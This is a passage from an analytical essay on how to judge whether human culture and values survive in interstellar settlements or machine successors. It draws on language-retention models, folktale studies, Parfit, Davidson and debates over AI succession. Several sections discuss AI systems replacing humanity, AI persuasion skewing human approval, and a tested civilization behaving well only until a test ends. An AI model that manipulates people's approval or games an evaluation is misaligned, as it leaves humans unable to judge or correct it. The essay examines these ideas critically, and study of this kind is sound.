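If a minimum share of the founders' culture must survive, that threshold is hard to meet after a long time, even when each generation passes on nearly everything it received. Suppose a culture consists of many separate features, and each generation passes on a share r of the founders' features that reached it. After n generations, the share that remains is rⁿ. If generations are 25 years apart and each passes on 99%, about 67% of the founders' features remain after 1,000 years, or 40 generations (0.99⁴⁰), and under 2% remain after 10,000 years, or 400 generations (0.99⁴⁰⁰).

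| Kept per generation | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | almost none | almost none |
| 99% | 67% | 1.8% | almost none |
| 99.9% | 96% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

A culture lasts about ten times as long if each generation loses a tenth as much of it. The total loss also depends on how many times somebody hands the culture on, and machines could make that number very large or very small. If each generation of machines trained its replacement after one year and passed on 99% of the culture it had received, about 0.004% of the original would remain after 1,000 years. If the machines instead copied their files with good error correction, they could keep nearly everything.

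Among other simplifications, the model gives every feature the same chance of loss, although some are far more stable than others. If one feature in ten has a retention rate of 99.99% per generation and the rest have 99%, then 11% of the features remain after 10,000 years instead of 1.8%, and most of those come from the stable tenth.

The model also assumes that customs are lost at random. People keep some customs because they are useful or enjoyable, and a settlement would probably keep a good method of storing water. Others will vanish because the conditions for them are gone, as rain dances might on a world without rain. Written records also allow a culture to recover what it has lost, which the formula rules out. European scholars revived parts of Greek philosophy from manuscripts after centuries in which few people in western Europe could read them. Realistic retention rates have to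 come from measurements of actual cultures.

### What languages have kept

Basic vocabulary is the part of culture for which researchers have the best figures. They take a list of common meanings, such as "two", "bird" and "drink", and record which languages use words that descend from the same ancestor. They then use a family tree of the languages to estimate how often speakers have replaced the word for each meaning.

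Pagel's *Correction* (2025) to a paper he wrote with Andrew Meade gives average half-lives for words in three language families. A word's half-life is the time after which it has an even chance of having been replaced. The average is 3,465 years for 200 meanings in the Indo-European family, which includes English, Russian and Hindi. It is 3,150 years for the Bantu languages of Africa and 1,980 for the Austronesian languages, spoken from Madagascar to Polynesia. The 99% model implies a half-life of about 1,720 years, so it somewhat overstates how fast this kind of vocabulary is replaced.

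In Indo-European, half-lives vary widely around the average, from about 1,100 years for the least stable meaning to 147,000 for the most stable. Number words and pronouns are among the longest-lasting words, and words such as *dirty* and *squeeze* are among the soonest replaced. Pagel reports that the best predictor of a word's rate of change is how often people use it. According to *Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution*, frequency of use accounts for half of the variation in that rate.

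The figures, including the one of 147,000 years, come from statistical models rather than direct observation. Researchers also disagree about how far back such methods work. Pagel and his colleagues identified about 20 very stable words, including *I*, *who*, *mother* and *ashes*, and used them to argue that many Eurasian languages had a common ancestor some 15,000 years ago. Most linguists had put the limit at around 8,000 years.

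Latin allows a more direct check, because its vocabulary survives in writing. *Adapting the AIS for geographic and phylogenetic research on language change dynamics* (Herce and Loporcaro, 2026) uses an atlas of local speech that fieldworkers compiled in Italy and Switzerland between 1919 and 1928. For 349 concepts at about 400 places, Herce and Loporcaro recorded whether the local word came from the Latin one. The Romance dialects shared between 54% and 77% of these words with Latin. The 99% model predicts that 45% would survive over 2,000 years, and Pagel's average rate for Indo-European predicts 67%.

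The comparison overstates inheritance in some ways. Herce and Loporcaro left out things the Romans had no word for, such as plants from the Americas, and didn't try to separate inherited words from borrowed ones. Priests and scholars went on using Latin for centuries, so some words may have returned to ordinary speech from books. However, Herce and Loporcaro also counted a local word as new if speakers had built it by adding an ending to the Latin word, which makes the loss look larger. Roughly two-thirds is still a reasonable estimate of the share of everyday words that survived two millennia.

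Other parts of culture may behave differently. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* looked at peoples who speak Kra-Dai languages, the family that includes Thai, and found that their basic vocabulary changed gradually while their looms changed in bursts. A word can also stay in use after its meaning has changed. *The counting principle makes number words unique* notes that the English *nice* comes from a Latin word for "not knowing". A settlement might keep the word *justice* for 10,000 years but use it for something we would call revenge.

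### What storytellers have kept

Stories are closer to values than number words are, and many lasted for centuries before anyone wrote them down. In *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales* (2016), Graça da Silva and Tehrani tried to find out how old such stories are. They recorded which of 50 Indo-European-speaking peoples told each of 275 tales of magic from an international index.

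They first tested whether the peoples who told a tale were more closely related, judging by their languages, than expected by chance. This was true of 100 tales. But related peoples often live near each other and might have picked up the stories from their neighbours, so the researchers compared the influence of related languages with that of living within 1,000 kilometres of each other. They found that inheritance mattered more for 76 tales, then worked backwards along the language tree to estimate which ancestral peoples had told these tales.

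They traced "Beauty and the Beast" and "Rumpelstiltskin" to between 2,500 and 6,000 years ago, although nobody wrote either down before the seventeenth century. They estimated an 87% probability that "The Smith and the Devil" goes back to the speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of the Indo-European languages, perhaps 6,000 years ago or more. In the story, a blacksmith sells his soul for the power to weld any materials together, then uses it to stick the buyer to something immovable. The buyer is the Devil, Death or a jinn in different versions, but the plot is much the same from India to Scandinavia.

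Three other tales looked equally old at first, but their probabilities fell to 50% or less under a stricter analysis. The first test would also pass about 14 of the 275 tales by chance even if peoples had inherited none of them. Another team found that geographic rather than linguistic closeness explained which European versions of "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" were alike. That tale had also failed Graça da Silva and Tehrani's first test, so the two results are compatible.

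Bortolini, Pagani and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring patterns of folktale diffusion using genomic data*, compared the distribution of folktales with people's genes. Their best explanation was that most tales pass from one people to another, less easily where the languages differ. They found only 15 tales that probably travelled mainly with migrating populations. d'Huy, Le Quellec and colleagues (2017), including Hans-Jörg Uther, who compiled the index of tales used in the study, objected to the data in *Studying folktale diffusion needs unbiased dataset*. Bortolini, Pagani and colleagues answered in *Reply to d'Huy et al* that their paper had already dealt with most of the criticisms, including the charge that the index covers some regions better than others, and that the rest were misunderstandings.

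The dispute is serious for the figure of 76 because Graça da Silva and Tehrani used the same index. This work also doesn't give a rate of loss, because researchers can only study tales that people still told when collectors arrived, and nobody knows how many tales told by speakers of Proto-Indo-European have since vanished. The story of the smith probably lasted 6,000 years without writing, but we can't infer from it that most stories last that long.

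### Settlements that drift apart

Wright and Oman-Reagan expect settlements around different stars to undergo "extreme cultural drift", because they can't exchange messages quickly with Earth or each other. They compare this with how cultures grew apart before modern communications, and think the effect in space could be stronger. They also expect each new culture to keep many traces of its founders, so they want a wide public discussion of who goes first.

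In the retention model, two settlements with the same founders lose features independently, so the share that both keep is the square of the share each keeps. If each keeps 99% per generation, they have 45% of the founders' features in common after 1,000 years and about 0.03% after 10,000. If one feature in ten is very stable, as in the earlier example, both settlements keep those stable features, and the overlap after 10,000 years is about 9%. The settlements would then probably still share a few features, many of them in everyday use.

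Founding a settlement may itself speed up change. Languages that have split many times have changed more than languages of the same age that have split less often. *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* reports an estimate that between 9.5% and 33% of change in basic vocabulary happens in bursts around such splits. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, built a model that allows for both gradual and sudden change, and found evidence of such bursts in the Indo-European languages too. They suggest two causes: a small group of founders may not carry everything the parent community had, and a new community may change its speech on purpose to set itself apart. Both seem likely if a few hundred settlers, or a few machines, start again at another star.

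The delay in messages may matter less than Wright and Oman-Reagan suppose. A conversation with Earth would take years, but a library or a steady broadcast from Earth could still supply a settlement with old and new culture. This would slow cultural drift only if the settlers wanted to listen.

### Chains without resemblance

The figure of under 2% raises the question of whether a lineage can survive when almost nothing at its end resembles its start. Parfit considered a similar question about persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He distinguished psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or still having an earlier intention, from psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Strong connectedness requires at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as an ordinary person has.

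An old woman may remember nothing of being five and share no aims with the child she was. But she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being thirty, and so on back to the child. She is still fully continuous with that child, even though no direct connections remain. In an earlier paper, Parfit imagined beings who live forever and change so much that their direct connections last only a limited time. He suggested that they could speak of their "ancestral" and "descendant" selves.

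A settlement that keeps 99% of its culture's features in each generation might have only 2% of its founders' culture left after 10,000 years. Another settlement might keep everything for 5,000 years, until a new government burns the archives, takes all children from their parents and teaches them a culture that a committee has just invented. Even if the second settlement also ends up with 2%, only the first descends from its founders through a continuous chain, because one generation in the second inherited almost nothing from the generation before it.

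It therefore makes sense for the descent criterion to set a threshold for how much is inherited at each step, instead of for how closely the last generation resembles the first. People today may have kept very little from their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, who had no writing, cities or metal tools. If descent required a large resemblance, today's human culture might not count as descended from theirs. A threshold on each step would count it, and would still exclude the pebbles, which inherit almost nothing at the first step. A reasonable version would require the first minds in the settlement to have taken over much of some human culture, and each later generation to have learned most of its own culture from the one before.

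A drawback of judging by descent is that small changes can add up to any change at all. A line of generations, each faithful to the last, could begin with people who abhor torture and end with people who enjoy it. Parfit thought that connectedness mattered more than continuity in one person's life, and someone who thinks the same about cultures will take little comfort in an unbroken chain if none of the original values survive. But that person wants particular values to survive, and so should use the content criterion.

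### A match without a history

The opposite case is a perfect resemblance with no chain of descent. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognize the friends, because he had never met them, or mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he had never learned the word.

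Suppose that lightning on a distant planet assembles a town of people who match the inhabitants of Lisbon atom for atom. They appear to speak Portuguese, quarrel about football and look after their grandmothers. By the descent criterion, human culture hasn't reached that planet, because nobody there learned anything from a human. If Davidson is right, the content criterion isn't met either, at least at first, because the townspeople's words and apparent memories aren't about anything and it is doubtful that they hold any values.

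Many philosophers find it hard to believe that Swampman has no wish to avoid a fire or save a child when he would flinch from the flames and help the child out of a river. If they are right, the town has Lisbon's values without its history, and whether that is enough depends on why someone wanted human culture to survive. The town would satisfy someone who wants there to be kindness around other stars, but not someone who wants the efforts of past generations to have contributed to what exists there, because the town would have existed even if those generations had never lived.

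### Upbringing and training

Machine minds at another star might descend from AI systems that learned from human text. Whether they would be descendants of human culture in the same sense as a child depends on how those systems' learning differs from a child's.

A child learns a culture by living in it. Adults talk to her, correct her, comfort her and tell her stories, and she can ask why. She also picks up unwritten customs, such as how close to stand to a stranger. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a collection far larger than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its developers then train it further on examples and ratings of its answers. Neither stage requires anyone to be fond of the model, and it has no childhood in which to take part in what it reads about.

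A model learns from text written in thousands of places and periods, so it takes in a much broader range of human culture than a child raised in one village. But the text covers people who wrote a lot much better than people who wrote little, and it includes opposing sides of many disputes. A model can learn to write like a Stoic and like a slave trader without living as either, while the child grows into a particular kind of person, in a particular family, with duties to people she knows.

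Carlsmith thinks Hanson concludes too quickly that AIs will have values like ours because developers train them to fit into the human economy. That is a fair criticism of Hanson's optimism, but descent requires that the machines acquired much of a human culture, not that they have similar values. A system that can use a human language, with its jokes, proverbs and arguments, has plainly acquired a great deal. Training can even pass on things that nobody meant to teach. For example, Liu and colleagues' small models picked up political opinions from mathematics answers.

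Human and machine descent may differ more in later generations. Human parents can't choose most of what their children learn from them, but machines that train their successors could choose nearly all of it, and might leave out whatever had no use in mining or navigation. Each such choice could cause inherited culture to be lost far faster than people forget it. An observer would therefore want to know what each generation of machines learned from, and how much of that material came from the generation before.

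If the settlement had kept no records of its descent, the observer could still look for traces of it, as linguists do. The best evidence would be arbitrary features, because useful ones could have arisen independently. Any society might work out fair division, but it is very unlikely to independently invent a story about a smith who sticks the Devil to a tree, or use a word like *two* for the number after one. The best evidence of descent is therefore often something few people would travel to another star to preserve.

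## Judging by whether humans would endorse the minds there

A settlement could keep the story of the smith and the Devil for 10,000 years and still become a place its founders would hate. Many people who hope something human will reach the stars wouldn't count that as success. They want heirs they could be proud of, but may not mind whether those heirs share their opinions, their ways of arguing or their ancestry. The endorsement criterion suits them because it requires only that humans would approve of the minds there as successors.

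People can use this criterion without listing values or describing good reflection, which seems like an advantage. But "humans would approve" has no definite meaning until someone decides which humans, at what date, what they know, and exactly what they are approving.

### Who approves, and of what

In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York for people who think AI might deserve to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a biologist there who wanted AI to work out how to merge humans with machines and accepted that only a select group would make the transition. Everyone in that group might approve of the result, so whether "humans" approve depends on whether the people left behind are asked too. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool for human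 flourishing. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

The date of the judgment matters because approval can change within a lifetime. Most Americans in 1958 would have faulted Americans in 2021 for accepting marriage between Black and white people. Likewise, the people who launch a settlement might approve of it even if it would later appal their grandchildren.

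The verdict can also depend on what the judges know. Suppose a settlement's minds are gentle and inventive, have no faces, and have taken a moon apart for its metal. An honest summary could mention any two of these facts, and people who read different summaries might well disagree. Nobody could tell the judges everything, since a full account of a civilization might take more than a human lifetime to read. A reasonable minimum is to include every fact that would change many people's answers.

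People also have to know what they are being asked to approve. Someone could welcome the existence of machine minds at another star but object to their ruling it or replacing humans. The alternative also matters, since someone who would rather send human settlers may still prefer machines to an empty planet.

### Actual and hypothetical approval

Approval can be actual or hypothetical. A surgeon may operate because the patient has signed a form, which is actual approval. If the patient is unconscious, the surgeon may operate because the patient would surely agree if she could answer, which is hypothetical approval.

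Actual approval is easy to record, but people may give it carelessly or without the facts, and nobody alive today can give it to a settlement that will exist in 10,000 years. Hypothetical approval avoids these problems, but no one can observe it. Surgeons can be confident that an unconscious patient with a burst appendix would agree to an operation because so many conscious patients have agreed to the same one. There is no such record for handing a star system to machines. A company that wanted to launch them could claim that everyone would approve if they understood, and nobody could prove it wrong. If "understood" means having all the facts, the claim also faces the difficulties of ideal-advisor theories.

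Even people's current opinions are poorly known. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel writes that most people are "definitely not okay" with human extinction if AI's success requires it. That is plausible, but it is her impression. No survey of a representative sample seems to have asked people whether they would accept AI as humanity's successor. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes the nearest thing, an informal Twitter poll its author ran to find out why many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, expect little of value from a future run by unaligned AIs. Neither the poll's respondents nor effective altruists are representative of the public. A proper survey would need to ask separately whether the machines may exist, whether they may govern, and whether they may replace us, and each question would have to name the alternative.

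### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella calls the AI he thinks people should aim to build a "worthy successor". According to an extract from *Wired* republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines it as a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, instead of humanity, decide how life develops from then on. This is a demanding form of the endorsement criterion, because people must approve of the machines as rulers and prefer them to other humans.

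He argues for it by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could carry it much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, we should let it. According to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future*, he wants a successor to have consciousness and autopoiesis, the ability to produce and maintain itself.

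Those traits don't guarantee that anyone would approve of the result. A conscious empire that built its own factories and bred its own slaves would have both. Faggella's definition excludes the empire, since few people would gladly be ruled by it. But the definition doesn't help a person who is unsure whether to prefer a particular AI, because it makes the AI's worthiness depend on whether she would prefer it.

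In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), the British cosmologist Martin Rees predicted that human thought would be a brief and primitive forerunner of a machine culture that spreads far beyond the Earth. He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains but not of computers. Machines also don't need the Earth's biosphere, and would have more room to build in interplanetary and interstellar space. Someone can accept this forecast without thinking that machines should inherit the Galaxy.

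Rees seems to have gone further on Faggella's podcast. The episode, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* (2025), is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to its description, he thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance to seed a more diverse and potent future, not losing our species. The wording is the podcast's, so it may be stronger than his own. Consciousness alone is a weak reason to step aside, because a conscious being can still be a tyrant.

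Another episode, The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, presents a milder idea. Carlsmith thinks the successor worth having is a wiser civilization, in which AI tools help people think more clearly about what is good. People could endorse that without agreeing to be replaced.

One guest at the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company, told Vox's reporter that he would accept the end of humanity because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. He approved of the machines because of their origin, and by the same reasoning he would approve of a cruel machine trained on the same text.

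### Christiano on children and companies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks people approve of machine successors too easily. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes him as saying that many people have "a strong intuition that we should be happy for" our AI descendants. In a 2018 essay about unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that aren't trying to do what people want, he traced this feeling to people's habit of picturing AIs as our children. He thought it would be just as accurate to picture them as companies. A soft-drinks company's distant successor might spread through the universe pursuing something like profit, and it isn't obvious that anyone should be glad about that.

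*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the opposite complaint. Its author suspects that people who expect almost no value from unaligned AIs are picturing a machine that makes paperclips, or minds with random wishes. Both complaints may be right. Anyone asked to endorse machine successors will picture something, and that picture may decide their answer before they learn anything about the minds themselves.

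Sympathy can also lead people to confuse whether a mind matters morally with whether it would be a good successor to humans. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano thought the link between the two was subtle. A cow's suffering matters, but that doesn't make cows good successors. An AI's suffering might matter in the same way, which would be a reason to treat it well but not to give it a planet.

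Christiano did think that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, and he described a deliberately implausible way to make one. People would simulate the Earth on a computer until evolution produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours. They would then test whether it was "nice", meaning that its members would hand control to a simulated civilization of their own if they were in our position and faced a serious risk of extinction. If it passed, people would show its members the real world and let them take over. His reason was the golden rule, since he would want others to do the same for us if the positions were reversed.

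The test would be hard to carry out. A civilization willing to hand power to anyone would be generous but dangerous, because it might choose a terrible successor. People would therefore have to find out whether it would choose as carefully as they were trying to. Its members might also suspect they were being tested and behave well until the test ended.

Even without the simulation, the golden rule gives people a reason to approve of minds very unlike their own. Minds with incomprehensible aims may still treat those weaker than themselves as they would want stronger minds to treat them. An observer could look for evidence of this in how a settlement treats those in its power.

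Christiano still preferred an aligned AI to an unaligned one, even if the unaligned one would probably be a good successor. People with an aligned AI could think for longer and decide later whether to hand over control, but they couldn't reverse a handover.

### Successors as a last resort

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça defend artificial successors only as a fallback. They imagine that climate change or an incurable virus is slowly killing everyone. Before the end, people could build humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular individuals. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. The robots would receive a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. They would also share some chosen traits, presumably including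 rationality, reluctance to harm others and a liking for the things humans like.

There wouldn't be enough robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider artists, who can express a wide range of feelings, and old people, who have experienced more. They also consider moral heroes, but doubt that a population of kind and submissive Klaras would make the best society, since living together sometimes takes toughness. They think the main ethical difficulty is who may decide when people don't all agree.

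Lavazza and Vilaça propose letting a machine-learning algorithm, which they call a "super-expert", select the traits and the individuals. Engineers would train it towards general aims such as non-violence and helpfulness. They think majority voting could hardly manage such a task, though people could vote to rely on the algorithm.

In that case, people would be approving a procedure before they knew what it would produce. A voter might support the algorithm but be horrified by the population it chose, and after the extinction nobody would be left to correct the choice. The algorithm wouldn't remove the disagreement between people, either, because someone has to decide what to train it for, and a pacifist and a general would give it different examples of good character.

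The philosopher Alexandre Erler doubts that the robots would be worth creating. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), he worries that the plan would use effort better spent on preventing extinction, though he grants that some insurance is sensible. His main objection concerns consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably lack it but would still preserve part of what is valuable about human life.

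Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did. In those years we might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano superbly and finish a novel, but nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks few people would accept. He also imagines a world of unconscious machines like AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, each reaching new levels of achievement in its own field with no one aware of it. He sees much stronger reasons to create conscious successors, and thinks it would be better still if they carried on the lives of particular people. Humanity would then go extinct as a species, but those individuals would survive in a new form.

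The sleepwalker example is a good argument against treating unconscious machines as equal replacements for people, but a weaker one against the fallback plan, where the alternative is that nobody survives. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the robots might restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution towards conscious beings. Someone who would turn down the sleepwalking years could still want caretakers who might bring back conscious life. Before approving, she would want to know how likely they were to succeed and how they would treat the creatures they made.

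### The case against succession

Some people oppose succession however good the successors might be. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a cleverer, kinder and happier boy, and she needn't believe that her son is worth more from an impartial point of view. Opponents of succession can prefer humanity in the same way, without seeing any need to justify this in neutral terms. Samuel similarly argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

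Successionists regard this as prejudice. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The charge has some force, because a preference can be natural without being good. Many people would rather lose some of the preferences they inherited, such as hostility towards outsiders. But most people who examine their preferences decide to keep their love for their family and not their grudges against strangers.

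The endorsement criterion also depends on what humans approve of, whatever their reasons. If people think carefully about a machine civilization and still refuse to be replaced by it, then by this criterion it is not an acceptable replacement, however much bliss it contains. A successionist can reply that these people are making a moral mistake. He may be right, but he is then judging the future by a standard other than human endorsement.

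This objection is to humans being replaced, so it has less force at other stars than on Earth, because machines in a system that no human ever visits replace nobody. A person could refuse to let machines take over the Earth and still be happy for them to have Gliese 445, unless humans had wanted to settle there.

Humanists who reject succession must still say how much humans may change. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo writes of a duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel reads this kind of humanism as allowing technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She objects that humans have never stayed the same, since even farming changed the shape of our jaws, and she calls for a humanism that distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A settlement of ordinary people would soon need such a distinction. After a thousand years in weak gravity, its members might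 look odd to a visitor from Earth, and a judge who approved only of humans as they are now would have to reject them.

### Approval that persuaders produce

Machines that need human approval have a reason to persuade people to give it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is a much smaller decision than accepting a successor, and the preprint's findings still need independent confirmation. But people's approval of a machine civilization may be poor evidence of what it is like if its own machines argued for it.

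Winning over more people can make their approval less informative. Suppose a panel judges two settlements it can't visit, one decent and one that tortures its children. After a neutral briefing, 30% of the panel approve of the decent settlement and 1% approve of the cruel one. After a month of conversation with a skilled machine advocate, 70% approve of the decent settlement and 65% approve of the cruel one.

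| How the judges learned about the settlements | Approve of the decent one | Approve of the cruel one | Chance that a settlement is decent if a randomly chosen judge approves of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral briefing | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Skilled advocate | 70% | 65% | 52% |

The last column assumes that the settlement was equally likely to be either one before the verdict. Judges approve far less often with the neutral briefing, but their approval is good evidence because they rarely give it to the cruel settlement. With the advocate, their approval is barely more informative than a coin toss.

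An organizer can therefore test a panel by including an invented settlement that nobody ought to accept. The organizer can also give both sides equally skilled advocates. If the verdict depends mainly on which advocate speaks last, the panel is judging the advocates rather than the settlement.

Some influence is harder to detect than a sales pitch. Christiano warned in his essay that engineers would be able to design AI systems to win people's sympathy. A child who grows up with a patient and funny machine companion may approve of machines for life, though none of them ever lied to her or argued for anything. Her affection isn't necessarily a mistake, and people come to trust one another in much the same way. But we can ask whether she would still approve after learning how its makers had designed it. She might not mind if they had simply made it kind, but would probably feel differently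 if they had tested 10,000 versions of its laugh to find the one that children obeyed.

### A chain of approving generations

Many people who reject sudden replacement would accept slow change as long as each generation approved of the next. But approval at each step doesn't ensure that the founders would approve of the result.

Suppose we could mark a society's values as a point on a line. Each generation approves of its children if their values are within 1 unit of its own. The children's values always differ by 0.8 units in the same direction.

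| Generation | Distance from its parents | Distance from the founders | Would the founders approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | No |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | No |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | No |

Every parent in the chain approves of its children, but the founders would have rejected anything more than 1 unit away from them. That limit already excludes their grandchildren, and the tenth generation is 8 units away.

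Real changes go in different directions. If each step of 0.8 is equally likely to go either way, the tenth generation has about a 25% chance of being within 1 unit of the founders. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, the chance is about 4%. Values also vary in many more ways than a line can show, so they can diverge in more ways.

Asking older generations as well would slow the drift. If great-grandparents must also approve, values can move no more than 1 unit over any three generations, so steady change can't exceed a third of a unit per generation. Values could still move more than 3 units in ten generations and 133 units in 400 generations. Only a fixed limit on the distance from the founders stops the drift, and that amounts to a content criterion with the founders' values as the list. If human settlers' values moved 0.8 units per generation, they would exceed a limit of 1 in the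 second generation.

A defender of the chain can say that it resembles how humans have always lived. The first farmers had no chance to approve of us, and few people think our lives need their approval. The chain also relies on actual approval from people who know their own children, whereas the founders' verdict on the tenth generation is hypothetical. This defence is reasonable if what matters is that no generation had its heirs forced on it, but it doesn't help someone who wants the founders to approve of what their descendants finally become.

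### Judging minds that don't exist yet

The philosopher David Roden doubts that anyone can judge posthuman minds in advance. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he describes posthumans, roughly, as descendants of humans or their technology that have become able to live outside the human social and technical world. He argues that we have no good reason to assume that their minds would work like ours, or even that we could interpret them. We might learn what they were like only by creating or becoming them. Rees similarly writes that machine brains in space may have insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse.

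If Roden is right, anyone who endorses such minds before they exist can't know what they are endorsing. Today's General Counsel reports that one speaker at a symposium of Faggella's in San Francisco proposed designing AI to pursue values beyond present human understanding. People might agree because they admired the proposal, but they couldn't be approving of values they don't understand.

Partial evidence may be enough for some judgements. A mouse that can't follow string theory can still learn whether a physicist feeds it or sets traps. People could observe how early machine minds treat those who depend on them, whether they keep promises that have become inconvenient, and what they do with small amounts of power. Parents already rely on evidence like this when they choose a guardian for their children, without knowing everything the guardian will think or do over the next twenty years.

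Such evidence becomes weaker as the minds change. Tests on Earth involve machines that still need humans for power, repairs and permission, but Roden is concerned with what machines become when they no longer do. On a ship bound for another star, machines could stop needing humans soon after launch. The early tests might justify approving of the minds on board and of what they plan to do on arrival. They would give much less reason to approve of minds that those machines' successors designed a thousand years later.

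Roden's argument is therefore strong against anyone who claims to know that posthumans will be worthy heirs for all time, but weaker against people who provisionally approve a particular mission after studying its machines and comparing the risk with the alternatives.

### A version someone could use

The criterion is trivial to meet if it requires only that each generation approve of the next, because machines that design their own successors will nearly always approve of them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, will approve of a successor that makes them faster. Even if humans had to approve of the first machines, one mistake or one clever advocate would be enough to get a machine like that approved.

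At the other extreme, if every human had to agree after being fully informed, nothing would qualify. Even if each of eight billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 0.03%. In reality, refusals are far more common. Lavazza and Vilaça cite anti-natalists, who think that pain and suffering outweigh the value of any possible life and that humanity should end itself. An anti-natalist would presumably reject a settlement of ordinary humans too.

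A usable version of this test could rely on a panel of a thousand people chosen by lot from everyone alive on a stated date. The panel's approval rate would usually be within about three percentage points of the rate if everyone went through the same process. The members would need time, translators, and experts who disagreed with one another. No one with a stake in the mission should choose what they heard, and the mission's machines could answer questions but not lobby. The organizers would ask separately whether the minds should exist, whether they should govern, and whether they should replace anyone, and would specify the alternative in each case. A second vote a year later would show whether the approval had lasted.

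The panel would also need a standard for how much approval is enough. Half is an arbitrary figure, and people might be reluctant to endorse any settlement so far away. The organizers could instead ask the same panel about a proposed human settlement with similar laws, dangers and record. If 62% approved of the humans and only 15% of the machines, people would clearly have rejected the machines in particular, but that would be hard to claim if 60% approved of the machines.

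To find out why, the organizers could give another panel the same two descriptions without revealing which settlers were machines. Suppose 58% of this panel approved of the machines. The first panel would then have objected mostly to the settlers being machines, and very little to how they behaved. People are entitled to that preference, but engineers couldn't satisfy it by making the machines behave better.

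## Deciding when to judge and from where

A panel that approves of a distant settlement is judging it as it was when the news left. By the time the panel votes, the settlement's rulers may be dead and its machines may have replaced themselves many times. Under the other criteria, too, the answer can change over time. A settlement can hold its founders' values on landing and lose them within a century, or argue openly for 500 years and then start jailing its critics. Its culture can pass from one generation to the next without a break until somebody burns the archives. The question "Have human values arrived?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a date, who will judge, and from where.

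### Three possible dates

The earliest reasonable time to judge is on arrival. Whatever lands is still close to what its makers launched, so they can fairly take the credit or the blame. But a judgment made then is mostly about the payload, because the settlement hasn't yet had to share out scarce water or punish anyone. If the payload is frozen embryos, it will be years before there are any people whose values can be judged.

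Judging a settlement after a fixed period, such as 1,000 years from arrival, gives it time to show what it does with its values. But the number is arbitrary, and 1,000 years is 40 generations for human settlers, a thousand generations for machines that replace themselves every year, and part of one lifetime for a mind that never ages. A settlement might also pass in year 1,000 and fail in year 1,001, so several checks would be better than one.

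Many people who talk about human values reaching the stars probably have the long run in mind, but there may be no final state to judge. Suppose a settlement is peaceful for 500 years, warlike for the next 500, and keeps alternating forever. Nobody can say whether it is peaceful "in the end", but we can still say that it is peaceful half the time.

The settlement may also end. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that one of many independent settlements would almost inevitably destroy civilization throughout the galaxy, perhaps with self-replicating machines, unless an extremely effective system of government covered them all. His argument depends on small risks adding up. If each of 1,000 settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster in any year, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be 63%. Nobody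 knows the real figure. But if every civilization dies eventually, even human settlers can't meet a criterion that requires values to last forever. It makes more sense to ask how long a settlement met the criterion, or for what share of its existence.

### When the long run becomes predictable

Nobody can wait to see how the long run turns out, but its outcome may become predictable early. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, defines a feature of the future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having more than a trivial probability. In "global value lock-in", powerful actors might adopt many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

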